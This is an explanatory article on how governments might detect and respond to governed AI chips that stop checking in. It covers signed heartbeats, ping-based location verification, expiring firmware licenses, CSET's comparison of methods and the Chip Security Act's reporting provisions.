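# Detecting when governed AI chips go dark: heartbeats, expiring licenses and offline checks

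## What a check-in is and why silence matters

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built to train and run large AI models in data centers. The United States restricts which countries may buy the most advanced of these chips, and researchers have worked out how rival states might limit their use by treaty. A chip is governed if its location or use is subject to a law, an export condition or an international agreement. Some proposals for enforcing these rules would have every governed chip report at regular intervals to a verifier, the party that judges compliance. Others would require the chip to renew a permit to keep working. Under either design, a chip that someone has stolen, seized or moved out of a monitored building should be detectable because it stops reporting or stops working.

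Suppose a declared data center, one whose owner has told the verifier what is inside, holds 100,000 governed chips, and 5,000 of them stop checking in. At eight chips to a server, the usual arrangement for the H100, that is 625 servers. Chips in large clusters routinely fail and get replaced, but usually a few at a time, so worn-out hardware is unlikely to explain losing 5,000 at once. A failed power feed or network switch might. The operator may have shut down a hall for maintenance, a digger may have cut a cable outside, or thieves may have taken the servers. The host government may also have seized a hall and disconnected it, in which case the chips are still in the building and possibly still running. At first, the verifier can't distinguish between these cases, because all it sees is that 5,000 expected messages did not arrive.

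Five thousand chips are a twentieth of that building's total, but they could still matter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses the same number as its example of a modest stock that could be combined with similar stocks at other sites for a large training run.

### The smuggler and the state

Most of the practical work on check-ins comes from export control. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the rules but largely loses sight of a chip once it has left the country. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner (2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*) that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller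 before it reaches its user, and that each sale is an opportunity for diversion. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is uncertain because researchers have to extrapolate from the schemes that came to light, and nobody knows what share of the total those represent. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes one large case, reported by Bloomberg, in which more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company within six months.

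The opponent here is a private, profit-seeking business with limited technical means. It will give up if evasion costs more than the chips bring in. Feldgoise describes the aim as detecting and disrupting the big smuggling rings, so BIS does not have to catch every chip. A list of chips that have stopped checking in would at least give investigators somewhere to start.

An agreement between rival states is much harder to police. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their report as an answer to how the American and Chinese governments would verify each other's compliance with a bilateral deal. In that case the suspect controls the building, the guards, the power supply and the network. It can order the staff to keep quiet, spend months extracting secrets from a few chips in a well-equipped laboratory, or cut the cable and report an accident. An export agency may be able to count on a friendly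 host government to let an investigator in, but the verifier of a treaty has to ask the suspect for access.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that the parties to a treaty can presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or can define the refusal itself as a violation. Silence would then count against a state, but only when it was clearly a refusal, so a state with something to hide would try to make its refusal look like a technical fault.

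### One heartbeat, step by step

A heartbeat, or check-in, is a signed message that a chip sends at set intervals, or in answer to a challenge, to show that it is still present. The challenge version needs three things in place beforehand. Each chip holds a device key, a secret number with which it signs messages that no other device should be able to sign. The verifier holds the matching public key, which is good for checking those signatures but useless for making them. And there is a chip registry, a list of governed chips with their owners and declared locations. One exchange then runs as follows:

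1. The verifier generates a nonce, a number that it will use only once, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its device key and sends the result back.
3. The verifier finds the chip's entry in the registry and uses the public key to check that the signature came from that chip and covers that nonce.
4. If the check succeeds, the verifier restarts the timer it keeps for the chip. If the timer reaches the end of the grace period before another valid reply comes in, the verifier treats the silence as a possible violation.

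Without the nonce, an owner could record one good reply, sell the chip and play the recording back every day. The device key prevents other computers from answering in the chip's place. Attackers will target this key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how an owner who managed to read the key could load it onto a second device, leave that device to answer the challenges, and move the real chip elsewhere. The verifier would keep receiving replies after the chip was gone.

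The registry matters just as much, because nobody can notice that a chip is missing if it was never registered. Scher and Thiergart therefore start with finding the chips, either by monitoring the factories that make them or by inspecting the data centers that declare them, and then turn to keeping track of them. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), likewise concluded that controls built into chips would need a system for tracking who owns the chips.

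By itself, a valid reply shows only that some device holding the right key had power and a network connection a moment ago. It does not show where the device was, so a smuggled chip can keep replying from another country if its new owner connects it to the internet. Most export-control proposals therefore also call for timing the reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. The chip can also include an attestation, which is a signed statement about its own state, such as its firmware version or usage counter reading.

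The nearest thing to this in commercial use is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that Nvidia offers to owners of its data center chips. As Nvidia describes it, a program called an agent runs on each server and gathers measurements from the chips, which the system signs using certificates held on the device. Once a day or on demand, the agent sends them to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The service also shows when each server was "last seen", which the release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* define as the time of the agent's most recent heartbeat while the server is online. The heartbeat therefore comes from a program that the customer installs, and only the less frequent attestation carries a signature rooted in the chip. This design is sensible for a maintenance tool whose users want it to work, but it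 is weak against an owner with something to hide, who can presumably switch off the agent and blame a software fault.

### A permission that lapses

With heartbeats, the verifier keeps the timer and nothing happens to the chip when it runs out, whereas an operating license puts the timer in the chip. The license is a signed digital permit that lets one chip do a fixed amount of work or run for a fixed time. O'Gara and colleagues describe a version in which the chip meters its own computation and, after using up the licensed amount, shuts down or drops to a reduced capacity until its operator obtains a new license. CNAS sketched an on-chip security module that would block the chip from operating without an up-to-date license from the manufacturer or a regulator. When the chip does all this checking itself, without a live connection, the scheme is called offline licensing.

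With heartbeats, the verifier notices that the 5,000 chips have stopped reporting and must then decide what to do, but anyone running the chips can continue indefinitely. With licenses, the chips stop working when their current licenses expire, even if nobody has noticed that they are missing.

If a chip needs a regularly renewed license to run, isolating it blocks the renewal, and the chip stops when its current license expires. An "off" command from the verifier only works if it reaches the chip. Whoever holds the chip can block the command by unplugging the network cable, moving the server into a shielded room or filtering the incoming traffic, and the chip will keep running. With an expiring license, a thief has to attack the chip itself by forging a license, falsifying the meter or disabling the circuit that stops it.

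The same asymmetry explains why check-in schemes rely on regular messages instead of an alarm that the chip sends when someone moves it. A thief can block either one just as easily, but the verifier will never know about a blocked alarm, whereas it expects heartbeats and will notice when one is missing. However, a law-abiding data center will also look suspicious if anything stops its heartbeats from getting through, and it will come to a halt if anything stops its license renewals.

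### When messages cannot get through

Some facilities are air-gapped, meaning they deliberately have no network link to the outside world. Operators who fear the theft of their models or data have good reason to want this. O'Gara and colleagues list how to reconcile location checks with air-gapped data centers among the questions that still need research. A network partition is a break in the connection that leaves the chips and the verifier both working but unable to reach each other, as when the digger cuts the cable. A denial-of-service attack overloads or blocks a service so that honest users cannot reach it. Someone who wanted to hide the loss of 5,000 chips could attack the verifier's servers this way, so that a million other chips went silent on the same morning.

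A designer has to decide in advance whether a chip that cannot complete a check will keep working (fail open) or stop (fail closed). The same choice already comes up in ordinary computing. Intel's Trust Authority service confirms the state of processors to software that relies on them, and for Nvidia's chips it depends on Nvidia's attestation service. Intel warns that when Nvidia's service is unavailable, Trust Authority reports an error and issues no confirmation, and that the nonce may expire during a long delay. Software that refuses to run without the confirmation would then fail closed, through no fault of its owner.

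These choices all affect breakout, an attempt to use governed chips for forbidden work and finish before others can stop it. AI training runs are usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a violator's gain depends on how many FLOP the diverted chips perform after they go dark and before someone stops them. A long grace period or a generous license spares honest owners many interruptions but also gives a violator more time.

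### What exists in late 2026

Software monitoring is in use and spreading. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips will have to use Fleet Intelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The service covers more than 100,000 data center chips, about as many as in the single building imagined above, and its records are used in BIS audits. Its attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, not on the H100 or other chips of its generation.

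A legal duty to verify chips' locations may follow. Congress is negotiating the Chip Security Act into the annual defense bill, with the final text due in December, according to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*; the version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a verification mechanism on exported chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires a kill switch. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track chips. Nvidia has not confirmed his account, which appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia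 Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster also plans a stricter bill for the new year under which advanced chips would need a license to operate.

This kind of licensing has a commercial precedent. O'Gara and colleagues note that Intel already sells licenses that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. But CNAS warned in 2024 that makers do not typically design commercial chip security to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip, and estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of work to close the gap. The tools for agreements between rival states are even further off. Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of the necessary technologies, and they expected on-chip methods to remain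 possible to circumvent until research made substantial progress.

There are four main views on what governments should ask for now. The most modest is that silence should only be a reason to open an investigation. The second is that silence should switch the chip off, through a license that expires unless the verifier renews it. The third is that governments should focus on inspecting chips in person at data centers, which Scher and Thiergart think states could begin immediately if they granted each other access. The fourth is that chips should have no built-in check-in or shutdown. Nvidia's position is close to this. When it launched Fleet Intelligence as an optional service, it said its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

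## The case for treating silence as a lead to investigate

Under the most modest of the four views, chips should check in, but a chip that fails to do so keeps running. Its serial number goes on a list for an investigator to work through. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes this use of check-ins. It lists several kinds of chip that a regulator should find suspicious, including chips that have never reported their location, chips that have stopped reporting, chips that reply but can't be located accurately, and chips that report an absurd location, such as the middle of the Pacific. A chip that smugglers divert before delivery and never connect would go on the list as never having reported, and the 5,000 chips missing from the declared data center would go on it as having stopped.

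Brass and Aarne also mention harsher responses, such as disabling a suspicious chip or slowing its links to other chips until the owner explains. The first reason to stop at a list of chips to investigate is that few people enforce export rules, and they have little information to work with. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's inspector general found that the bureau was not effectively monitoring checks on sensitive goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong (OIG 2026). Managers had not made sure that anyone carried out the open checks that the auditors reviewed.

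Nobody has a good count of the missing chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. On December 3, 2026, senators repeatedly asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that allegedly diverted them to China. He gave no number (McGuire, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2026). A registry that recorded each chip's owner and latest reply should at least have contained that number.

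A list of sites with silent chips helps investigators even if most of those sites are innocent. Suppose that investigators can visit 100 of 10,000 sites a year, and that smugglers have taken chips from 20 of them. If the investigators choose at random, they will find one such site every five years on average. If 200 sites have silent chips, and 10 of the 20 are among them, 100 visits to sites on that list would find about five in the first year, even though 95% of the listed sites are innocent. (These numbers are invented, and the length of a real list would depend on how often chips fall silent for innocent reasons.) Because the chips keep running, a mistaken entry leads only to a phone call or a visit, so the verifier can act on weak evidence, which would be much harder to justify if the response were to switch off someone's data center.

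The list could also be cheap to produce. Brass and Aarne thought that a software-only system for checking that chips are outside restricted countries would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. At the prices in the Russian smuggling case, $1 million would buy about 27 chips. Their estimate covers only the location checks, not the work of following up leads.

### How timing a reply limits distance

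Since a smuggled chip can keep answering from abroad, the verifier also needs some idea of where each answer comes from. Brass and Aarne preferred ping-based location verification, which estimates a chip's location from how long its signed replies take to reach several landmark servers in known places. Its errors range from roughly 10 to 1,000 km depending on the method, whereas GPS is accurate to a few meters in good conditions, but it is harder to fool. They note that anyone can fake GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, and that satellite reception is unreliable indoors. They found similar weaknesses in methods that rely on nearby cell towers or Wi-Fi.

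A follow-up memo, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven professors and turns the idea into a procedure:

1. The verifier sets up landmark servers, mostly by renting capacity from cloud companies. It places them more densely near the borders of restricted countries, where a small error matters most.
2. The landmarks ping each other. They know how far apart they are, so they can learn how delay relates to distance on the local networks.
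3. The chip's owner adjusts the firewall to let the pings through. The chip connects to a landmark and proves its identity with a certificate that the manufacturer installed. Most AI chips cannot handle the network protocol themselves, so the server's ordinary processor relays the messages, but only the AI chip can sign them.
4. That landmark gives the chip's address to other landmarks near its claimed location. Each one typically sends 20 pings and keeps the shortest round-trip time.
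5. Each landmark halves its shortest time to estimate the one-way delay, then converts the delay into a maximum distance. This puts the chip inside a circle around the landmark.
6. The system works out where the circles overlap. The chip should be somewhere in that region.
7. The system repeats the whole measurement later and compares the results.

The landmarks keep the shortest round-trip time because congestion and detours can only lengthen a trip. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km of distance.

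If a landmark in Singapore pings a chip 20 times in a data center about 30 km away in Johor, southern Malaysia, the replies might take between 4 and 11 milliseconds. Half the shortest time is 2 milliseconds, and light travels about 200 km per millisecond in fiber, so the chip can be at most 400 km away. This limit is loose because routers, indirect cables and processing account for most of the delay. Light needs only 0.3 milliseconds to cover 30 km of fiber and back. But the limit still rules out China, since a reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

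Now suppose smugglers move the chip to Shenzhen and connect it, and its best time is 35 milliseconds. The circle now has a radius of 3,500 km and contains both Shenzhen and Johor. The smugglers can make the circle larger by delaying the replies, but they can't bring the time down to 4 milliseconds. Sending the traffic through a server in Johor wouldn't help, because each nonce would still have to travel to Shenzhen for the chip to sign it, and the signature would have to travel back. A radio link is faster than fiber, at about 300 km per millisecond, but even a perfectly straight one would need about 17 milliseconds for the round trip.

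A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves very little. The owner of a chip that really is in Johor could also add 31 milliseconds to every reply, but that would only throw away the proof that the chip was where it should be. AI Frontiers accordingly treats an unusually wide area of possible locations as a red flag in itself.

O'Gara and colleagues present location verification as a way for owners to provide evidence that their chips have not gone to restricted buyers. If owners must provide that evidence, the regulator may treat a chip whose replies are too slow to clear it as if it were at the most worrying point inside the circle of places it could be, given the delay. A chip that never replies has no upper limit on its delay, so its circle covers the whole planet. An honest owner with a landmark nearby can clear up the matter with a quick reply that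 a smuggler cannot give, so silence that continues after the verifier has asked about it is stronger evidence of smuggling than a single missed message.

A limit based only on the speed of light gives very large circles, so the memo recommends a tighter estimate from the landmarks' measurements of each other. This estimate is a curve that about 95% of the measured distances fall below, so roughly one true distance in 20 is greater than the estimate. A cheater could also exploit it. If ordinary traffic around Singapore covered only 50 km per millisecond of round-trip time, the system would place a chip with a 4-millisecond reply within 200 km. But a chip 350 km away could reply just as fast over dark fiber, a private cable without the usual congestion and detours. It would look closer than it was, though never closer than the speed of light allows. Brass and Aarne thought that faking locations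 on a large scale would be impractical for almost anyone except a state if the regulator also kept a chip registry. When the suspect is a state, the verifier would be safer using the speed-of-light limit and paying for more landmarks.

The system's precision in practice is uncertain. The memo cites one study that located machines in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and another that achieved similar precision in the United States using 450. Both studies come from general research on locating internet-connected machines, so a firewalled AI data center might be harder to locate. In countries with poor infrastructure, internet providers sometimes route domestic traffic through other countries, which lengthens the delays.

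Timing checks don't protect against a stolen device key, because a small computer in Johor could hold a copy of the key and answer on time. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognizing each chip by the physical quirks of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

### When a missing answer becomes a lead

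A verifier that opened a case after every missed reply would soon have more cases than it could handle. The memo recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only when the suspicious readings form a consistent pattern. It proposes this for chips that seem to be in the wrong place, but the rule suits missed replies equally well. In the meantime, the verifier can trace the route messages take through the network, check IP address databases, and ask the internet provider about faults.

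When the 5,000 chips fall silent, the verifier can first check whether the other 95,000 in the building still respond. If they do, the building's outside connection is probably working and the problem is inside. The verifier can then check whether the operator gave notice of maintenance, ask the operator for an explanation, and finally send someone to the site. Each step leaves fewer innocent explanations, and the verifier spends little before the visit.

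Comparing silent chips across sites can also give investigators leads. Brass and Aarne expect regulators to prefer monitoring groups of chips with something in common, such as the same buyer or shipping company. If 5,000 chips go silent in one hall, the operator is the obvious person to ask. If they go silent in small lots at 40 companies that all bought from one reseller, investigators should look at the reseller, even though none of the companies might have seemed worth a visit by itself.

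This works only if owners announce the silences they can foresee. The memo would require them to report resale and decommissioning, so that nobody can pass off a diverted chip as legitimately offline. CNAS (2025) likewise recommended that BIS require notice of exports, reexports and changes of ownership. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), the proposal would cover foreign transactions involving more than 100 items in the export category for computers that contain advanced AI chips, and the exporter would have a month from the start of the transaction to report it. Those terms suit the sales database CNAS had in mind better than a check-in system. With a three-day grace period, a lawfully sold chip could be on the list of suspects for weeks before the paperwork arrived. A smuggler could also avoid the reporting requirement by selling 100 items at a time.

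Scrapping needs a stricter rule than resale. Once the verifier accepts that a chip no longer exists, it stops expecting replies, so a false report would permanently hide a working chip. If the owner's word were enough, false reports would be the easiest way to evade the scheme. The verifier could ask to see the remains, at least for large batches.

A chip that is switched off can't respond to a ping. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compares on-site, video and ping-based checks that governments could have running in about a year, and notes that pings reveal little while chips are being shipped or stored. A new chip therefore needs a deadline for its first report. Without one, a chip diverted on the way to its buyer would never be overdue.

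Nvidia has not published such rules for its own system. It announced that cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, but gave no start date and did not say what would happen to operators that declined, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

### Machines that vouch for their neighbors

The landmarks are outside the building, so they can't detect a chip being moved from one hall to the next, and they lose contact with every chip at once when someone cuts the cable. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighboring machines confirm each other's presence. This shows that the machines are together, but not exactly where they are.

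Servers can check their distance from one another using the same physics as landmarks, but on a much smaller scale. Light travels about 200 meters through fiber in a microsecond, so if one server receives another's signed reply within 2 microseconds of its request, the two are at most 200 meters apart. The true distance is shorter because switches and processing use up part of that time. If thieves took 625 of the servers in a hall, the rest would stop getting replies from them and could report which were missing.

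Neighboring servers could also help distinguish theft from a broken connection. If a digger cut the cable, the servers could keep checking each other and hand over signed records of those checks when the connection came back. Records without a gap would show that the machines had stayed together during the outage. A facility that wanted few outside links might connect only one server to the landmarks and have the others prove they were close to it, though a truly air-gapped facility could not allow even that one link.

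The weakness is that machines that move together can keep answering each other's checks. If a government seized a hall and cut it off, the 5,000 chips inside would go on exchanging valid replies, and only chips elsewhere in the building would detect the loss. If it seized the whole building, no neighbors would be left to report it, and the verifier would again have to find out why 100,000 chips had gone silent.

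### What CSET found when it compared methods

The most thorough comparison of ways to locate chips comes from Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who published *Tracking AI Chips* in 2026. As Feldgoise explained to Tavenner, they judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They applied these criteria to five families of methods:

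- physical inspections, in which someone visits the chips;
- mail-in inspections;
- video inspections;
- inventory management tools; and
- geolocation, which includes GPS, estimates based on the networks that a chip connects to, and pings.

Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough. The researchers recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the criteria, which for now means physical inspections or pings.

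They then compared the cost of those two methods by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating the cost and the expected number of diverted chips detected in each. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This is plausible, because one more ping costs almost nothing once the landmarks are running, while every inspection requires a person's time and travel. Since the result held in every scenario, it doesn't depend on one lucky assumption, though it still depends on the ranges the researchers chose to explore. It also counts detections without considering the strength of the evidence, and serial numbers that an inspector has read in a server rack are much better evidence than a slow reply to a landmark's ping.

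CSET concludes that the best approach is probably a ping system plus a small number of physical inspections. Feldgoise sees inspections as especially useful for following up. Supporters of the list have a similar division of labor in mind, in which pings help identify where to look and people then check in person. He expects the checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but says nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

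He describes the leads as chips that turn up outside their intended locations. But a smuggler who knows about the pings can leave a chip disconnected, so that it doesn't turn up anywhere. If the verifier ignores silence, pings will catch only smugglers careless enough to connect their chips. Investigating silent chips would mean that smugglers have to explain every chip they take. How much BIS benefits from a ping system may therefore depend as much on its rule for missing answers as on the precision of its landmarks.

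CSET also acknowledges that pings have serious limits. Voltgrid News reports that CSET considers them accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart. If a chip moved from its declared building in Johor to another one across town, its ping results would be much the same. Pings also can't show who is using a chip, which matters when a customer in another country rents it over the internet.

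The Megaspeed affair shows that much can go wrong even when no chip is in the wrong country. According to McGuire, the company passed to a new Singapore-based owner three weeks after Washington barred sales to firms headquartered in China. It had no customers and almost no money, but it then bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, and the sellers needed no license because on paper it was a Singapore company. Any of those chips that stayed in Southeast Asia could have answered every ping promptly and correctly. On November 16, 2026, the administration began requiring licenses for exports to Singapore, Malaysia and several other countries, and barred China from renting large quantities of chips that it is not allowed to buy. A location check can't enforce the rental ban, because the rented chips never move.

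### What the Chip Security Act would require

In June 2026, Representative Huizenga submitted a detailed version of the Chip Security Act for the House's annual defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). It would require the Commerce Department to start assessing the options as soon as the bill became law, report to Congress within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. Exported chips would then need a "chip security mechanism" that could reliably verify whether someone had diverted them to a country under an American arms embargo or to any other country the department named.

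A ping through a trusted landmark server would count as a mechanism, and so would a periodic audit or inventory at the approved site. Companies headquartered in the United States could also attest that all their chips were accounted for, if they kept continuous and secure control of them, and the Commerce Department could accept the same from others it considered reliable. Commerce could approve further methods and set different requirements for different regions and companies. Audits and attestations don't need a network connection, so an air-gapped data center could comply. An American cloud company might attest to the chips at its own facility abroad, while a foreign operator that Commerce did not trust would probably have to accept visits.

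The bill's most important clause for silent chips covers reporting. Under it, the final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. Commerce would first have to allow a reasonable grace period to check or repair the mechanism. The duty would also cover evidence of tampering. This is very nearly the policy that supporters of the list want, because a missed check would lead to a report instead of a shutdown. But the bill lets Commerce decide whether to impose the duty and how long a reasonable grace period is. The chip registry is also optional. Commerce could record each exported chip's location and current user, and could require everyone from the designer to the distributor to supply the information.

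The clause on kill switches and geofencing (limiting where a chip will work) states only that Congress is not requiring them. It does not ban them, so CAIS Action Fund overstates the clause when it argues that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. A similar provision covers changes to the hardware, so the first checks would probably run on software or firmware and rely on whatever protection the chip already gives its device key. The clause has not settled the objections that Nvidia and the chip industry's main association have to built-in tracking.

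The requirements have gaps. They would not apply to chips inside the United States, so a theft from a data center in Virginia would not trigger a report under the Act. Commerce could waive the rules if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and that other conditions applied, including that enough foreign chips were available. Rehman points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, which would give an operator time to move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March required chips to have a mechanism "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's June text requires one only as far as is consistent with the recommendations that Commerce itself would send to Congress.

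Supporters also see a benefit for exporters. CAIS Action Fund argues that without location checks the government must either restrict exports broadly, which pushes buyers toward Chinese chips, or allow more exports and accept more smuggling. Huizenga's text would have Commerce consider more flexible rules for countries if the chips sent there carry the mechanisms.

The Chip Security Act has been moving through Congress since May 2025. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report posted by Senator Banks's office in July, cited multiple sources who expected the Senate's defense bill to include the act along with two other export-control measures, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. McGuire wrote on December 5 that Congress was likely to pass three export-control measures by the end of the year, including those two. The Chip Security Act was not yet law on that date. If it passes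 in December with Huizenga's deadlines, the final rule, including any duty to report a chip that fails its check, could come as late as December 2027.

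## The case for chips that stop working when their license runs out

A list of silent chips helps only if someone investigates them. In the invented example of 10,000 sites, the chips at 15 of the 20 diverting sites would still be running after a year of well-aimed visits. Supporters of operating licenses want a limit that applies even when nobody follows up. Stolen chips would stop when their licenses ran out, without the verifier having to find them or persuade a foreign government to let an inspector in.

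A chip that will soon stop working is also hard to sell. The chips in the Russian smuggling case were worth about $37,500 each, and few buyers would pay that for a week of computing. Regulators could also withhold licenses more widely if a leading AI system turned out to have very dangerous capabilities, as Petrie (2024) points out in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*.

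*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes expiring licenses central to its proposed Compute Pause Button. A national regulator or treaty body would give each chip a quota of FLOP. Renewals could be automatic in normal times, but the authority would refuse them if, for example, someone had moved the chip to a prohibited country or a new export rule covered its owner.

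However, automatic renewal weakens the claim that nobody has to act. A thief would have to request licenses in somebody else's name, but a smuggler's front company is the registered owner of the chips it bought and can apply like anyone else. Megaspeed would presumably have received licenses for as long as its paperwork looked right. A front company could then email the licenses to wherever the chips were. A valid license is therefore evidence that an authority approved the chip, but not of the chip's location.

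The regulator could close this gap by making renewal conditional on a location check or an inspection. Petrie suggests that a regulator could ask for a chip's location and purpose in the license application, and could stop licensing any chips found missing during a random inspection. If renewal depended on a regular location check, a chip that missed one would shut down by default. To keep the chips running, a smuggler would have to explain the missed check, as would an honest owner whose network switch had broken.

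### Two reports from January 2024

CNAS and the research organization RAND published reports on chip licensing in January 2024. CNAS saw licenses as a way to enforce rules against owners who had acquired chips in violation of an export agreement or refused a legally required check. It proposed introducing them in stages. Manufacturers would first send a firmware update to chips exported to places with a high risk of diversion, tying each chip's operating license to the terms of its export license. They would then make the chips tamper-evident, so that inspectors could find marks left by an attack, and later work toward chips that resisted tampering without the need for inspections.

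The RAND report by Kulp and colleagues broke the problem into parts, which O'Gara and colleagues list as the license, the meter, and the throttling action that takes effect when the license is used up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes RAND's throttling action as a drop to 1% of the chip's normal performance. At that speed, 5,000 stolen chips would do the work of 50.

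If an expired license slowed a chip instead of stopping it, an honest owner whose renewal arrived late could still save work and run diagnostics. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues against complete shutdown on similar grounds, because not every threat calls for one and it would disrupt other work on the same system. But a thief could also keep using the slowed chips. In a very large theft, even 1% of normal speed might be useful, since 100,000 chips at that speed would have about as much computing power as 1,000 at full speed.

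### How the firmware design works

Petrie's 2024 paper turned these outlines into a procedure. The procedure uses only firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip, because a manufacturer can update firmware on chips it has already sold. Petrie aimed for the simplest scheme that could be ready within a year.

Each license is a small file with three entries: the number of clock cycles that it allows, the device ID of the one chip that may use it, and a license ID. A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key. The chip then works as follows:

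1. When it starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware. If someone has altered the firmware, the chip refuses to start.
2. It looks in its memory for a license and checks four things. The device ID must be its own, the license ID must be higher than any it has used before, the allowance must be reasonable (a negative number would fail), and the regulator's signature must be genuine.
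3. If no license passes, the chip reports that it needs one and refuses to compute.
4. If a license passes, the chip records the license ID as used and adds the allowance to its meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, which the manufacturer signs. If an owner replaced that key with their own to sign their own licenses, the manufacturer's signature would no longer be valid and the chip would not start.

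Petrie's example license allows 10^15 clock cycles. At 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles per second, that lasts 10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. A chip running continuously at that speed would need 54 such licenses a year. If the owner slowed the chip to 1 GHz, each license would last 11.6 days but still allow only 10^15 cycles.

An attacker could try to avoid the licensing procedure by loading older firmware that the manufacturer signed before licensing was added. Many chips guard against this with rollback protection, which keeps a version number in secure memory that can only go up and rejects any firmware with a lower number. According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 has both secure boot and rollback protection. Petrie infers from this that the H100 could probably support the design, though the public documents do not show how much secure memory is free.

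The defenses against other attacks are less certain. Someone with physical access might interfere with the wires that carry the meter's signal, find a way to run work without triggering the usage check, or disable the part that halts the chip. To protect the meter, Petrie recommends taking several readings and canceling the rest of the license if they disagree, but he leaves the defense of the halting mechanism to whoever implements it. He argues for the firmware version on the grounds that such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Those obstacles would matter much more to a smuggler who wants to make money than to a government with its own chip laboratories.

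### Using a license twice, or saving it for later

If an owner could reuse a one-week license on the same chip, they could run the chip indefinitely. The chip can prevent this by recording the IDs of used licenses, but only if the owner can't edit the record, and ordinary flash memory is easy to rewrite. Having the chip sign the record would not be enough, because the owner could copy the memory before using a license and restore the copy afterwards, with its signature still valid.

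Petrie's preferred remedy is to record used licenses in eFuses, microscopic fuses that a chip can burn but not restore. But a chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. If it had 100 and burned one per license, it would run out in less than two years if each license lasted a week. To cover five years of continuous use, each license would have to last at least 18 days, which may be longer than the regulator wants.

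An owner could also stockpile licenses, using each only once but collecting more than the chip needs, so that the chip can keep running after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie would ideally let a chip store several spare licenses so that a late renewal did not interrupt work, but a thief who takes the chip also gets the spares. With three spare week-long licenses in memory, each of the 5,000 stolen chips could run for another 20 days.

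The regulator could limit how many unused licenses it allows per chip. It could also require an attestation that the chip has used its earlier licenses before issuing more, as Petrie proposes. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a real-time clock, which keeps track of the date, so that each license can include a deadline for activation. A thief could then no longer activate spare licenses once their deadlines had passed.

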